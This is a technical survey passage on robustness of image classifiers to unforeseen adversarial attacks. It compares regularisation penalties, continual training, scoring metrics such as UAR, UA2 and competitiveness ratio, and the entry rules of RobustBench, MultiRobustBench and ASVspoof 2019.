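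In 2025, Dai and colleagues proposed a simpler penalty, adversarial ℓ2 regularisation (ALR), which measures how far an attack moves the model's raw outputs from those for the unaltered image. By the triangle inequality, the variation of the outputs is at least this distance and at most twice it, so the two penalties should behave alike. The bound behind ALR compares any two attacks C₁ and C₂, neither of which has to contain the other:

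$$L_1(h)-L_2(h)\le M_1\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{x'\in C_1(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2+\max_{x'\in C_2(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2\Big)+D$$

M₁ limits how fast the loss changes with the output, and D accounts for using a sample of n images. For a loss between 0 and 1, 10,000 images and 95% confidence, D is only about 0.014. The bound has one term for each attack, and training on C₁ directly reduces only the C₁ term. If C₂ is unseen, its term may still be very large. The theorem therefore gives a reason to use the penalty but doesn't guarantee that it will help.

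Dai and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models on a single attack and tested them on twelve: ℓ2, ℓ∞, StAdv, ReColor and the eight core attacks of ImageNet-UA. They also tried a penalty based on uniform random noise, which doesn't require searching for a damaging change. The table's averages over the eight core attacks are calculated from the separate results for each attack.

| Training attack and penalty | Unaltered images (%) | Training attack (%) | StAdv (%) | ReColor (%) | Mean of the eight core attacks (%) | Worst of all twelve for each image (%) |
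|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, none | 91.1 | 70.0 | 0.8 | 33.7 | 49.6 | 0.1 |
| ℓ2, variation | 90.0 | 70.4 | 13.4 | 49.0 | 52.5 | 5.4 |
| ℓ2, ALR | 89.6 | 70.3 | 17.4 | 51.0 | 51.8 | 5.9 |
| ℓ2, random noise | 88.3 | 66.7 | 26.2 | 60.2 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| ℓ∞, none | 85.5 | 51.0 | 6.3 | 56.3 | 51.4 | 1.3 |
| ℓ∞, variation | 82.6 | 51.5 | 19.0 | 62.1 | 51.9 | 5.1 |
| ℓ∞, ALR | 83.2 | 51.5 | 19.5 | 61.0 | 51.3 | 5.5 |
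| ℓ∞, random noise | 78.0 | 40.6 | 42.3 | 70.0 | 50.8 | 8.4 |

The penalties help a great deal against StAdv and ReColor, long the field's standard unseen attacks. Against the eight core attacks, they add two or three points after ℓ2 training and almost nothing after ℓ∞ training. The evidence that steadier outputs bring general robustness is therefore much weaker than tests on StAdv and ReColor alone would suggest.

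The random-noise rows are also the closest evidence here on manifold regularisation, which likewise discourages a model from changing its output under random changes. The comparison is imperfect because these models were trained on adversarial examples, which manifold regularisation does not use. Random noise gave the highest accuracy under StAdv and ReColor, but with ℓ∞ training it lowered accuracy on the training attack by ten points. Random changes can make a model more stable in directions that the training attack never covers, but they seem to be a poor substitute for that attack within its own bound.

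### Transfer on ImageNet

In the 2019 version of their paper, Kang and colleagues trained 48 models on ImageNet-100 and used eight attacks, scoring each model by comparison with specialists. Raising the ℓ∞ training strength ε from 8 to 16, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, improved the ℓ∞ score but lowered the average score on six other attacks. ℓ2 training did better on those six, and they tried to improve on it by training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 jointly, using the MAX rule.

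| Training | Unaltered images (%) | Score on ℓ∞ | Score on ℓ2 | Mean score on the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ2, ε = 2400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| ℓ2, ε = 4800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |
| ℓ∞ at 8 and ℓ2 at 2400 | 76.5 | 80.0 | 87.3 | 50.8 |
| ℓ∞ at 16 and ℓ2 at 4800 | 68.4 | 81.5 | 87.9 | 50.9 |

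Stronger ℓ∞ training hurt even ℓ2 robustness, which fell by 12 points. Joint training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks scored 50.9 on the six other attacks, compared with 50.7 for the best ℓ2 model, and took twice the compute. The ℓ2 models already scored about 80 on ℓ∞ attacks, so adding those attacks to their training added little. Combining less similar attacks did no better. A model trained jointly on ℓ∞ and elastic attacks never matched the elastic score of a model trained at moderate strength on elastic attacks alone.

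ℓ2 training helped substantially against every attack except fog, including the elastic, snow and Gabor attacks, which look nothing like ℓ2 noise. Containment can't explain that, and neither can the bounds, which require some knowledge of how the unseen attack moves the model's features. A plausible explanation is that ℓ2 training removes a reliance on fragile details that many attacks exploit, but these scores alone cannot confirm it.

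For the 2023 revision, Kang and colleagues implemented nineteen attacks and chose eight as the core of the benchmark. The score is the unweighted average of accuracy under those eight, so it is not comparable with the 2019 numbers. For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, ℓ2 training raised the score from 1.6% to 13.9%, and ℓ∞ training raised it to 10.0%. The ℓ∞ score rose at each step as the training bound went from 2/255 to 4/255 and 8/255. The decline seen in 2019 did not reappear, but it had begun only above roughly 8/255, the largest bound in the new experiment.

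Several models did better with no adversarial training at all. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a newer network that its designers pretrained on a large image collection, classified no images correctly under an ℓ∞ attack at 4/255 but scored 19.2% on the eight core attacks. An ℓ∞-trained model from the same line, ConvNeXt-base, scored 22.3%. The similar averages hide very different strengths:

| Attack | ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training (%) | ConvNeXt-base, ℓ∞ training (%) |
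|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.0 | 39.0 |
| Snow | 4.0 | 30.2 |
| Wood-grain rings | 34.4 | 47.9 |
| Elastic | 39.1 | 23.8 |
| Gabor noise | 23.1 | 12.8 |
| Glitch (colour shifts in bars) | 21.4 | 12.9 |
| Pixelation | 15.5 | 9.7 |
| Kaleidoscope (coloured polygons) | 16.1 | 2.5 |

The models differ in size and pretraining as well as in adversarial training, so the comparison does not isolate one cause. It does suggest that ℓ∞ training protects best against attacks that make many small pixel changes, and that general progress in image recognition helps with larger alterations.

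Combining adversarial training with image augmentation seems promising for the same reason. On the CIFAR-10 version of the test, PixMix, which blends training pictures with patterns such as fractals, scored 15.0% alone, and ℓ∞ training at 4/255 scored 37.3%. Together they scored 45.1%, with slightly higher accuracy on unaltered images than ℓ∞ training alone. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, perceptual training scored 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best ℓp-trained model, and adding variation regularisation raised the perceptual model's score to 29.5%.

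### Adding attacks after release

Since no method makes a model robust to every future attack, Dai and colleagues combine the penalties with continual robust training, in which a defender briefly fine-tunes the model after discovering each new attack. Their CIFAR-10 sequence begins with ℓ2, then StAdv, then ℓ∞. In the simplest version, each update uses only the newest attack.

| Stage | ℓ2 (%) | StAdv (%) | ℓ∞ (%) | ReColor (%) |
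|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 training | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 |
| after StAdv update | 45.5 | 54.5 | 6.1 | 42.0 |
| after ℓ∞ update | 70.5 | 11.2 | 41.6 | 63.5 |
| ℓ2 training with ALR | 69.8 | 48.2 | 34.0 | 65.5 |
| after StAdv update with ALR | 62.2 | 61.5 | 21.4 | 70.9 |
| after ℓ∞ update with ALR | 69.2 | 47.3 | 42.1 | 68.6 |

Without the penalty, training on StAdv nearly eliminated the model's robustness to ℓ∞ attacks, which the defender had not yet encountered. Training on ℓ∞ next restored ℓ2 robustness without any ℓ2 examples, but destroyed most of the robustness to StAdv. Robustness therefore transfers easily between ℓ2 and ℓ∞, while gaining robustness to warps reduces robustness to pixel noise and vice versa, much as in Tramèr and Boneh's second theorem. ALR makes these changes smaller but does not eliminate them.

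Replaying older attacks during updates helps more. Dai and colleagues' preferred version draws one known attack per batch, favouring attacks on which the model currently does badly. After a third update, on ReColor, this version with ALR reached an average accuracy of 58.9% over the four attacks and 34.9% under the worst attack for each image. Training from scratch with MAX gave 54.2% and 37.4%, and took 61 hours instead of 27.

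A fairer comparison is fine-tuning with MAX and no penalty, which reached 57.7% and 36.0% and also took about 27 hours across all stages. ALR makes the initial training about twice as long but shortens the three updates from 18 hours in total to about 10. The faster updates help a defender who has to patch a model quickly, but robustness does not clearly improve. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch on all four attacks gave better results than continual training.

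Which penalty works also depends on the training stage. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNette models on 144 pairs of an initial and a new attack. Adding ALR during fine-tuning usually raised accuracy under the worse of the two attacks, by as much as 8.7 points. Random noise improved accuracy on unseen attacks when added in initial training, but lowered accuracy for many pairs when added in fine-tuning.

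## How scores combine attacks of unequal difficulty

Testing a defence on many attacks produces a list of accuracies, which an evaluator must combine into one number to rank it against other defences. Attacks differ greatly in difficulty, so 30% accuracy may be close to the best anyone has achieved under a strong attack but a poor result under a weak one. Some scores ignore this difference, while others correct for it by comparing the defence with a specialist model. The ranking of two defences can depend on which kind of score the evaluator uses.

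### Two invented defences

In the following invented example, two defences classify images into ten equally common classes. Two of the three attacks come from the same family.

| Attack | Specialist (%) | Defence A (%) | Defence B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| small ℓ2 change | 80 | 76 | 52 |
| large ℓ2 change | 40 | 32 | 20 |
| warp | 50 | 10 | 30 |

Defence A nearly matches the specialists on ℓ2 changes, as a model trained on them might, but does badly on warps. Defence B is mediocre on everything. The scores in use give these results:

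| Score | Defence A | Defence B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain average of the accuracies | 39.3 | 34.0 | A |
| accuracy under the union of attacks (assumed) | 8 | 14 | B |
| UA2 formula, small ℓ2 change and warp | 43 | 41 | A |
| UA2 formula, large ℓ2 change and warp | 21 | 25 | B |
| UAR on ℓ2 | 90 | 60 | A |
| UAR on warps | 20 | 60 | B |
| mUAR | 55 | 60 | B |
| average CR | 65.0 | 58.3 | A |
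| worst-case CR | 20 | 50 | B |
| expected CR | 69.4 | 60.0 | A |
| maximum CR | 25 | 50 | B |

### Scores without a yardstick

The separate accuracies give the most detail. They show that A is weak against warps, which no single number in the second table does. But Dai and colleagues point out that papers usually report them for a few attack types at one strength each, and a reader can't easily compare two lists of 180 accuracies.

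The plain average counts a point of accuracy equally under every attack. A's 24-point lead on small ℓ2 changes therefore outweighs its 20-point deficit on warps, even though the specialist shows that small ℓ2 changes are much easier to withstand. An attack so strong that every defence has almost no accuracy under it lowers all the averages but hardly affects the ranking.

Accuracy under the union of attacks counts an image as correct only if the defence classifies it correctly under every attack. The three separate accuracies don't determine this score. A's could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, depending on whether the images it classifies correctly after the warp are also classified correctly after the ℓ2 changes, and B's could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. The table assumes 8% and 14%. Dai and colleagues object that one very hard attack can dominate this score. If the test also included an attack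 that turned every image the same grey, both defences would have at most 10% accuracy under the union, and most of the difference between them would disappear.

UA2, or Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy, is the score that Kang and colleagues use in the 2023 revision of ImageNet-UA. It is a plain average with one strength per attack:

$$\mathrm{UA2}(f)=\frac{1}{|\mathbf A|}\sum_{A\in\mathbf A}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f)$$

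Here **A** is the set of eight core attacks and ε_A is the strength chosen for attack A. Kang and colleagues define low, medium and high strengths and report the medium ones, after a study with human viewers to check that the pictures keep their meaning. Their test contains no ℓ2 attack, so the invented example borrows only the formula. In that example, the evaluator's choice of strength determines which defence leads, with defence A ahead at the small ℓ2 change and defence B ahead at the large one.

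An average of eight accuracies can also hide large differences that cancel out. DINOv2, a large network pretrained without labels, has a UA2 of 27.7%, while a smaller network trained on ℓ∞ attacks has 25.8%. DINOv2 is 38 points better against the attack that overlays coloured polygons and 38 points worse against the JPEG attack, so its two-point lead comes entirely from the other six. Without a reference point, readers also can't tell whether a low accuracy reflects a weak defence or an attack that no defence could withstand, unless they find another model that did better. For example, a ResNet-50 trained on ℓ2 attacks classifies only 0.3% of images correctly under the polygon attack, but DINOv2 classifies 46.2% correctly, so the task is not impossible.

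### Scores relative to a specialist

In their 2019 work, Kang and colleagues corrected for difficulty with UAR (Unforeseen Attack Robustness), which they compute separately for each attack family:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A,M)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

M is the model under test, and ε₁ to ε_n are the tested strengths, six for each attack family. ATA, adversarial training accuracy, is the highest accuracy that a fixed type of network reached at a given strength when trained on attack A. mUAR is the mean UAR across attack families. In the invented example, defence A's UAR is 100 × (76 + 32)/(80 + 40) = 90 on ℓ2 and 100 × 10/50 = 20 on warps, so its mUAR is 55.

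In the OpenAI announcement of the score, Kang and colleagues explain that a UAR near 100 on an unforeseen attack means the defence does about as well as one with prior knowledge of it. They also warn that too narrow a range of strengths can reverse the conclusions. They therefore choose the strengths in three steps:

1. Start with a strength so small that a model trained on it does about as well as an ordinary model on unaltered images.
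2. Keep doubling the strength until the specialist's accuracy on ImageNet-100 falls below 25%, or people can no longer recognise the pictures.
3. From these strengths, keep the six at which the specialists' accuracies come closest to those for ℓ∞ attacks.

The calibration has to use specialists because an undefended model fails long before an attack reaches its full allowance. Even so, the attack families aren't matched well in difficulty. At the largest strength, specialist accuracy is 64.7% for fog, 12.9% for ℓ∞ attacks and 1.1% for JPEG attacks. Dividing by the specialists' accuracies removes much of this difference.

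Within a family, UAR gives little weight to the hardest strengths because it adds up the accuracies before dividing. On ImageNet-100, the accuracies of the six ℓ∞ specialists add up to 362.8, and the one for the largest strength contributes 12.9. A defence that matches the other five but gets every image wrong at the largest strength therefore still has a UAR above 96.

The competitiveness ratio (CR) of Dai and colleagues comes from their game between attacker and learner. It divides the accuracy of model h on the test attack set K by the best accuracy that any available model could reach:

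$$\mathrm{CR}(h;K)=100\times\frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{multi}}(h,K)}{\mathrm{acc}^{*}_{\mathrm{multi}}(K)}$$

They define four forms. Two of them compare the model with a specialist on each attack P and then combine the ratios:

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{ind-avg}}=100\times\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^{*}(P)}\right],\qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{ind-worst}}=100\times\min_{P\in K}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^{*}(P)}$$

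The other two combine the accuracies before dividing:

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{exp}}=100\times\frac{\mathbb{E}_P[\mathrm{acc}(h,P)]}{\mathbb{E}_P[\mathrm{acc}^{*}(P)]},\qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{max}}=100\times\frac{\min_P \mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\min_P \mathrm{acc}^{*}(P)}$$

Defence A has ratios of 95, 80 and 20, so its average CR is 65 and its worst-case CR is 20. A has the higher average CR but B has the higher mUAR, because average CR counts the ℓ2 family twice, once for each strength, and mUAR counts it once.

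This imbalance doesn't arise on MultiRobustBench, where every attack type has twenty strengths. UAR already adjusts for the difficulty of each attack type by dividing by the specialists' accuracy, although Dai and colleagues argue that mUAR can still be biased by it. With equal numbers of strengths, the two scores differ only in how they weight strengths within a type. Both can still be unbalanced if several types measure nearly the same thing. For each pair of attacks, Kang and colleagues compared the UARs of models trained on neither, and found that scores on different ℓp attacks rose and fell together. Three of the nine types on MultiRobustBench are ℓp attacks.

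Average CR also barely reflects accuracy on unaltered images, which count as one attack among 181. A defence that lost 20 points of that accuracy and nothing else would lose about 0.1 points of average CR.

Expected CR is the same as UAR when all the attacks belong to one family and count equally. It is an average of the separate ratios, weighted by the specialists' accuracies, so easy attacks count for more. In the example, the small ℓ2 change gets 47% of the weight. Dai and colleagues found expected CRs were higher than average CRs, which suggests the defences compare better with specialists under easy attacks than under hard ones.

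Maximum CR can compare results on two different attacks. A's lowest accuracy is 10%, on warps, while the specialists' lowest is 40%, on large ℓ2 changes, so the quotient of 25 doesn't describe A's performance on either attack. Maximum CR also can't be lower than worst-case CR. It divides the defence's lowest accuracy by the lowest accuracy of any specialist, and dividing instead by the accuracy of the specialist for that same attack would give an equal or lower number. Dai and colleagues rank defences by the two "ind" forms because those compare results on the same attack.

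### The specialist as a yardstick

Dai and colleagues get the specialist's accuracy on an attack by training three copies of ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on that attack for 100 passes through the data. They keep the version of each copy with the highest robust accuracy on the test set after any pass, then average the three accuracies. For unaltered images, they use three ordinary models instead.

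Picking the best pass on the test set makes the reference accuracy slightly too high, which lowers the CR of every defence. Using a small network and ordinary adversarial training has the opposite effect, because a better network or method might reach higher accuracy. This second effect is probably larger, so published CRs are likely to overstate how close the defences come to the best possible accuracy.

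A defence can also beat the specialist, which puts its CR on that attack above 100. Nine of the 16 defences on the leaderboard use networks larger than ResNet-18. Dai and colleagues accept this and say that it lets the score reflect improvements in architecture. That helps someone choosing a finished model, but for someone comparing training methods it mixes the effect of the method with that of the network.

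Average CR also lets strength on known attacks make up for weakness elsewhere. Suppose a designer trains a larger version of defence A, which reaches 92% and 48% on the two ℓ2 attacks and still 10% on warps. Its ratios are 115, 120 and 20, so its average CR rises from 65 to 85 without any gain on warps. If the evaluator capped each ratio at 100, the average would be 73.3. Worst-case CR stays at 20 with or without the cap.

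But larger networks don't always raise CR. Dai and colleagues trained four sizes of ResNet on LPIPS-bounded attacks and found that the two smaller ones generally had higher CRs. They suspect that the larger ones overfitted to the training attack. More training data had a clearer effect. A ResNet-18 trained with a million extra synthetic images reached an average CR of 69.14, compared with 67.76 for the best defence on the leaderboard. Dai and colleagues call this the state of the art, but they used quicker ℓp attacks for this experiment and say that its scores are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

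Kang and colleagues recommend comparing every defence, whatever its architecture, with specialists (models trained on the tested attack) that use ResNet-50 for ImageNet-100 and ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10. Fixing the specialists' architecture makes scores comparable across papers. It also saves a great deal of computing, because training a single specialist on ImageNet-100 takes at least 192 GPU-hours, while testing a defence at one strength takes about one GPU-hour. Kang and colleagues don't require the specialist to have trained at the tested strength. Their training draws a random strength up to the maximum for each batch, so the best model for a given strength has usually trained with a higher maximum.

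A weak specialist distorts the score more than a large network does. If Laidlaw and colleagues' StAdv-trained CIFAR-10 model were the specialist, their perceptually trained model would have a CR of about 120 on StAdv, an attack it never trained on. It is impossible to tell from the ratio alone whether the perceptually trained model is exceptionally robust to warps or direct training on StAdv works poorly. The LPIPS specialists on MultiRobustBench may also be weak, because they train on Fast-LPA, a quick search, while the test takes the worse result from two slower and stronger searches.

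The distortion is greatest when the specialist hardly beats guessing. Kang and colleagues' JPEG specialist has 1.1% accuracy at the largest strength on ImageNet-100, where a model that gives every image the same label is right 1% of the time. On that one attack, such a model would have a ratio of 91. The effect on the overall score depends on when the evaluator divides:

- UAR adds the accuracies over the six JPEG strengths first. The constant model gets 6/356.2, or 1.7, which is close to the 1.8 or 1.9 that undefended networks scored.
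- Average CR would take the six ratios first and then their mean. The same model on the same attacks gets 16.5, nearly all of it from the strength at which the specialist failed.

UAR thus gives little weight to the strengths at which defences are most likely to fail. Average CR gives full weight even to strengths where the specialist's accuracy is the least reliable basis for comparison. This matters in practice because MultiRobustBench includes strengths well beyond the usual training bounds, up to 0.1 for ℓ∞ changes. An evaluator could leave out any attack whose specialist barely beats guessing, since comparing a defence with that specialist gives almost no information.

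### The stability constant

Dai and colleagues' second measure, the stability constant (SC), is meant to detect sudden drops in accuracy. If two attacks are about equally difficult and the defence knows one of them, it should do about as well on the other. The SC is the largest violation of this rule:

$$\mathrm{SC}(h)=\max_{P,\,Q}\ \left|\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)-\mathrm{acc}(h,Q)}{s(P)-s(Q)}\right|$$

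P is an attack in the defence's knowledge set and Q is any other attack in the test. The difficulty s of an attack is the specialist's error on it. The maximum covers only pairs whose difficulties differ by at most α, which Dai and colleagues set at 3 percentage points. Lower values are better. The formula does not depend on direction, so a defence that does unexpectedly well on an unfamiliar attack gets the same penalty as one that does unexpectedly badly.

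Suppose defence A was trained on the small ℓ2 attack, where the specialist's error is 20% and A's accuracy is 76%. The evaluator adds an attack on which the specialist's error is 22% and A's accuracy is 43%. Dividing the 33-point difference in A's accuracy by the 2-point difference in the specialist's error gives 16.5. If the specialist's error on the new attack had been 20.1%, the same accuracies for A would have given 330.

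The published values show that this happens in practice. Perceptual adversarial training has an SC of 5823, and the same training with variation regularisation has one of 4947. Two accuracies can differ by at most 100 points, so a ratio of 4947 requires two attacks whose difficulties differ by no more than about 0.02 points, or two of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. That difference is far too small to be a meaningful measure of difficulty.

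The other values fit the same explanation. A specialist's accuracy, averaged over three runs, is a multiple of 1/30,000. If the defence's accuracies on two attacks differ by k images and the specialists' differ by m/30,000, the ratio is 3k/m. The SCs of the four ℓ2-trained models are 457.71, 904.71, 940.29 and 1110, and all four fit m = 7 to the last printed digit. Probably one pair of almost equally difficult attacks determines all four values, and the models' accuracies on that pair differ by 10.7, 21.1, 21.9 and 25.9 points. This would also explain why changing α affected the SC of only one defence.

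The exception is manifold regularisation, whose SC is 1.75. Every pair in the formula must start from an attack in the defence's knowledge set. An LPIPS-trained model has 21 starting points (twenty LPIPS strengths and the unaltered image), but manifold regularisation has only the unaltered image. The formula can therefore pair that image only with attacks so weak that their specialists come within α, set at 3 points, of an ordinary model's accuracy on unaltered images. When Dai and colleagues reduced α to 1 point, manifold regularisation's SC fell to 0, which would normally mean perfect stability. They chose 3 points partly so that defences of this kind would have a usable value.

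Adding an attack to the knowledge set adds pairs to the maximum, so the SC of an unchanged model can rise but never fall. Designers who disclose another training attack can therefore worsen their result but not improve it. The values 1.75 and 4947 don't show that manifold regularisation is more stable, let alone thousands of times more stable.

Dai and colleagues recommend comparing SCs only between models with the same training threat model, advice repeated on the MultiRobustBench website. Models in such a group have the same knowledge set and the same possible pairs of attacks. Variation regularisation, which was designed to reduce this kind of drop, has a lower SC than standard adversarial training in all three groups where both appear: 1801 against 2309.5 for ℓ∞ training, 904.71 against 1110 for ℓ2, and 4947 against 5823 for LPIPS. The size of the improvement is less certain than its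 direction, since each value may depend on a single pair of attacks.

### A constant guess

A simple thought experiment tests worst-case CR. Take a model that ignores the image and always answers "cat". This is arithmetic, not an experiment anyone has reported. On ten equally common classes, the model is right 10% of the time, and no attack can change that, because no change to the image affects its answer. A specialist's accuracy can't exceed 100%, so

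$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{ind-worst}}=100\times\frac{0.10}{\max_{P}\mathrm{acc}^{*}(P)}\ \ge\ 10$$

The highest worst-case CR that Dai and colleagues report for a real defence is 3.30, and the constant guess scores at least three times that. Its SC is 0, the best possible value, because its accuracy never varies.

The best defence has a worst-case CR of 3.30, which means that some attack in the test reduces its accuracy to 3.3% or less. Dai and colleagues report that every defence does worse than random guessing. A model can do this badly because an attacker with full access pushes each image towards a wrong label, which is possible only if the model responds to the image. Dai and colleagues note that an untrained network is essentially guessing, so it keeps about 10% accuracy even under the worst attack. When they trained on ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks, worst-case CR dropped quickly during the first 50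 passes through the data. As the network learned to recognise images, it also became responsive to changes that training did not cover.

The result also exposes a flaw in the score, since a model that always answers "cat" is useless. Worst-case CR reflects a model's performance on only one attack, and it includes accuracy that comes from chance. In the invented example, defence A's 10% accuracy on warps is no better than guessing, yet it produces a ratio of 20. An increase in worst-case CR from 3 to 8 could mean that a defence has become more robust, or that it now depends less on the image and is moving towards a constant guess. The three real defences with the highest worst-case scores classify only about 72% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 88.9% for the defence with the highest average score. They are far from constant guessing, but their lower accuracy is a reason to check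 whether their high worst-case scores reflect robustness.

The benchmark's entry rules would exclude the "cat" model because they require nonzero gradients. That rule is meant to keep the attacks reliable, and a designer could satisfy it with a model whose class scores vary slightly with the image but whose top answer is always "cat". This model would have the same worst-case CR.

Subtracting chance accuracy from both the defence's and the specialist's accuracy before dividing would fix part of this. The constant guess would score 0, A's ratio on warps would fall from 20 to 0, and B's from 60 to 50. All the published defences would have negative worst-case scores. But the correction makes dividing by a weak specialist's accuracy even less reliable, so an evaluator would still have to drop attacks on which the specialist barely beats chance. Requiring a minimum accuracy on unaltered images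 is simpler and would exclude the constant guess.

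## How benchmarks treat defences trained on some of the test attacks

UAR, UA2 and CR are calculated the same way whether or not a model's designers trained on the test attacks, so benchmark organisers have to account for this difference in their rules, and the same score means something different under each policy. Organisers can give each threat model its own leaderboard, ask designers not to train on the test attacks, admit every defence and publish the overlap between its training attacks and the test attacks, or supply the training data and hold some attacks back.

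### A separate leaderboard for each threat model

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranks image classifiers on separate leaderboards for ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ2 attacks and common corruptions. The ℓ∞ bound is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and the ℓ2 bound is 0.5. Each leaderboard tests the threat model its entrants trained on, so a high score means the model does well within one bound that its designers knew in advance.

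Croce and colleagues explain this choice partly by the faults of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, which ran many attacks against many defences. They repeat Carlini's criticisms that DEEPSEC averaged results over attacks instead of taking the worst, used excessively large changes, and tested defences under threat models other than those used in training. Kang and colleagues, however, built ImageNet-UA specifically to test defences under threat models not used in training.

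The entry rules are about whether an attack can give a reliable result, not about how designers prepared. Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of model:

- Models whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, such as those with thermometer encoding.
- Models that use randomness when classifying. The same image may get different labels on different runs, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
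- Models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image, because computing gradients through that process is very difficult or expensive.

Designers must also have a public paper describing their method and must give the organisers the trained model, though the model need not be public. They can post a result temporarily without handing over the model if they run the standard attack themselves. The organisers mark such entries "unverified" and may delete them later.

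The standard attack is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. The last, Square Attack, queries the model without using its gradients. It should find little that the three gradient-based attacks missed, so if it lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points, the software warns that the result may be unreliable. This warning appeared for one model that had 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with the 52.4% its designers had reported. When Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once, the model's accuracy fell to 7.4%. They also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, and they list both AutoAttack's figure and the lowest accuracy that anyone has found.

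Defences trained on the same attacks can still differ in other ways, such as how much training data they used. Croce and colleagues mark entries that used extra data because extra data gives a clear advantage. In the 2021 revision of their paper, the best CIFAR-10 model with extra data had 66.56% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks. The best model without it had 64.58%, although that model had trained on additional synthetic images.

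The leaderboards then held 127 entries, of which 83 were for ℓ∞ attacks, 18 for ℓ2 attacks and 26 for corruptions. Croce and colleagues suggested future leaderboards for several ℓp attacks combined and for a broad set of changes unseen in training. They also warned that a good result does not guarantee safety in deployment, since their threat models may not cover all realistic ones.

### Attacks reserved for testing

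In the earlier version of ImageNet-UA, Kang and colleagues advise designers not to train on its six attacks and encourage them to train on others. They describe this as customary in research on models whose test data differs from their training data. Designers who test on the image corruptions in ImageNet-C follow the same custom. RobustBench also has leaderboards for such corruptions, but its listed conditions for new entries don't specify which corruptions a designer may train on.

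The 2023 revision makes this advice a rule. Kang and colleagues also require defenders to let attackers compute gradients. In addition to the eight core attacks, they provide eleven others that defenders can use to tune their settings or test a new method more fully.

This split gives designers attacks to tune on besides the test attacks, which the earlier version lacked. But the two groups may be too alike. In all nineteen attacks, PGD adjusts a set of hidden variables, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes, and a program turns these into an altered image. Kang and colleagues picked the core eight for their diversity and effectiveness, not for being unlike the other eleven. Tuning on the eleven could then amount to tuning on the test, as Mintun and colleagues found with ImageNet-C's validation corruptions.

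Designers who do not train on the test attacks should expect much lower scores than they would get by training on them. In the earlier experiments, the best ℓ2-trained model had an mUAR of 50.7, while the highest UARs on individual attacks, presumably from models trained on those attacks, were all above 80 and often above 90.

Whether a defence complies can depend on how the organisers name the attacks. For example, the elastic attack is adapted from StAdv, so a designer who trains on StAdv has trained on a very similar warp without using the test attack itself.

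### Admitting everyone and publishing the overlap

In MultiRobustBench, Dai and colleagues kept RobustBench's three technical restrictions but put no limit on training attacks. They ran 2,880 evaluations and ranked all 16 models together. The "% Attacks Seen" column shows how much each model's declared training attacks overlap with the test attacks.

Readers have to adjust for preparation themselves, but the website lets them choose which attack types count towards the displayed scores. For example, they can remove the three ℓp families to see how a model trained on them does on the rest. The ranks don't change with this selection, because Dai and colleagues want them to reflect a diverse set of attacks. The site can also plot "CR-in" beside "CR-out", apparently a model's scores on attacks inside and outside its knowledge set. This plot is more useful for judging robustness to unseen attacks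 than the overlap percentage, which doesn't show how much the model gained from the overlap.

The site includes some attacks that do not affect the ranks, such as snow, fog, Gabor noise and changes to the whole image like shifts in hue or brightness. Dai and colleagues leave out the whole-image changes because they are much weaker than StAdv and ReColor.

Testing so many attacks leaves less time for each, so Dai and colleagues use only two of AutoAttack's four methods for the 60 ℓp attacks among the 180. They omit Square Attack, so the test cannot produce the warning that exposed the overrated model on RobustBench. They also limit the benchmark to CIFAR-10, because testing large networks or ImageNet models at this scale would take too much computation. In December 2025, MultiRobustBench still had only its two CIFAR-10 leaderboards. Its tables had gained a column for the amount of computation,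 and the column for extra data now referred to extra real data.

### Known and unknown attacks in one test

Organisers who supply the training data can decide in advance which attacks will be new to entrants, as they did in ASVspoof 2019, a challenge on detecting fake speech. A speaker verification system checks a person's identity by voice, and an attacker may try to fool it with synthetic speech or a recording of the real person. Entrants build a detector that separates genuine speech from these fakes. The fakes are ready-made recordings that are not optimised against the detector, so the attacks are fixed rather than adaptive.

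For the part of the challenge on synthetic speech, the organisers used 17 systems. Text-to-speech systems generate speech from writing, while voice conversion makes one person's speech sound like another's. Hybrid systems generate speech from text and then convert the voice. *ASVspoof 2019* (2021), a later paper on the challenge, gives this division:

| Kind of system | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
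| text-to-speech | 4 | 6 |
| voice conversion | 2 | 2 |
| hybrid | 0 | 3 |
| total | 6 | 11 |

The training data and the development data, which entrants use for tuning, contain fakes from the six known systems. The evaluation data contain fakes from the eleven unknown systems and two of the known ones. By design, an entrant who uses only the supplied data has therefore seen 2 of the 13 evaluation attacks (15%). The overlap is easy to miss because the evaluation attacks have their own labels, A07 to A19. *Texture-based Presentation Attack Detection for Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020) points out that A16 and A19 are the same as the training attacks A04 and A06, respectively.

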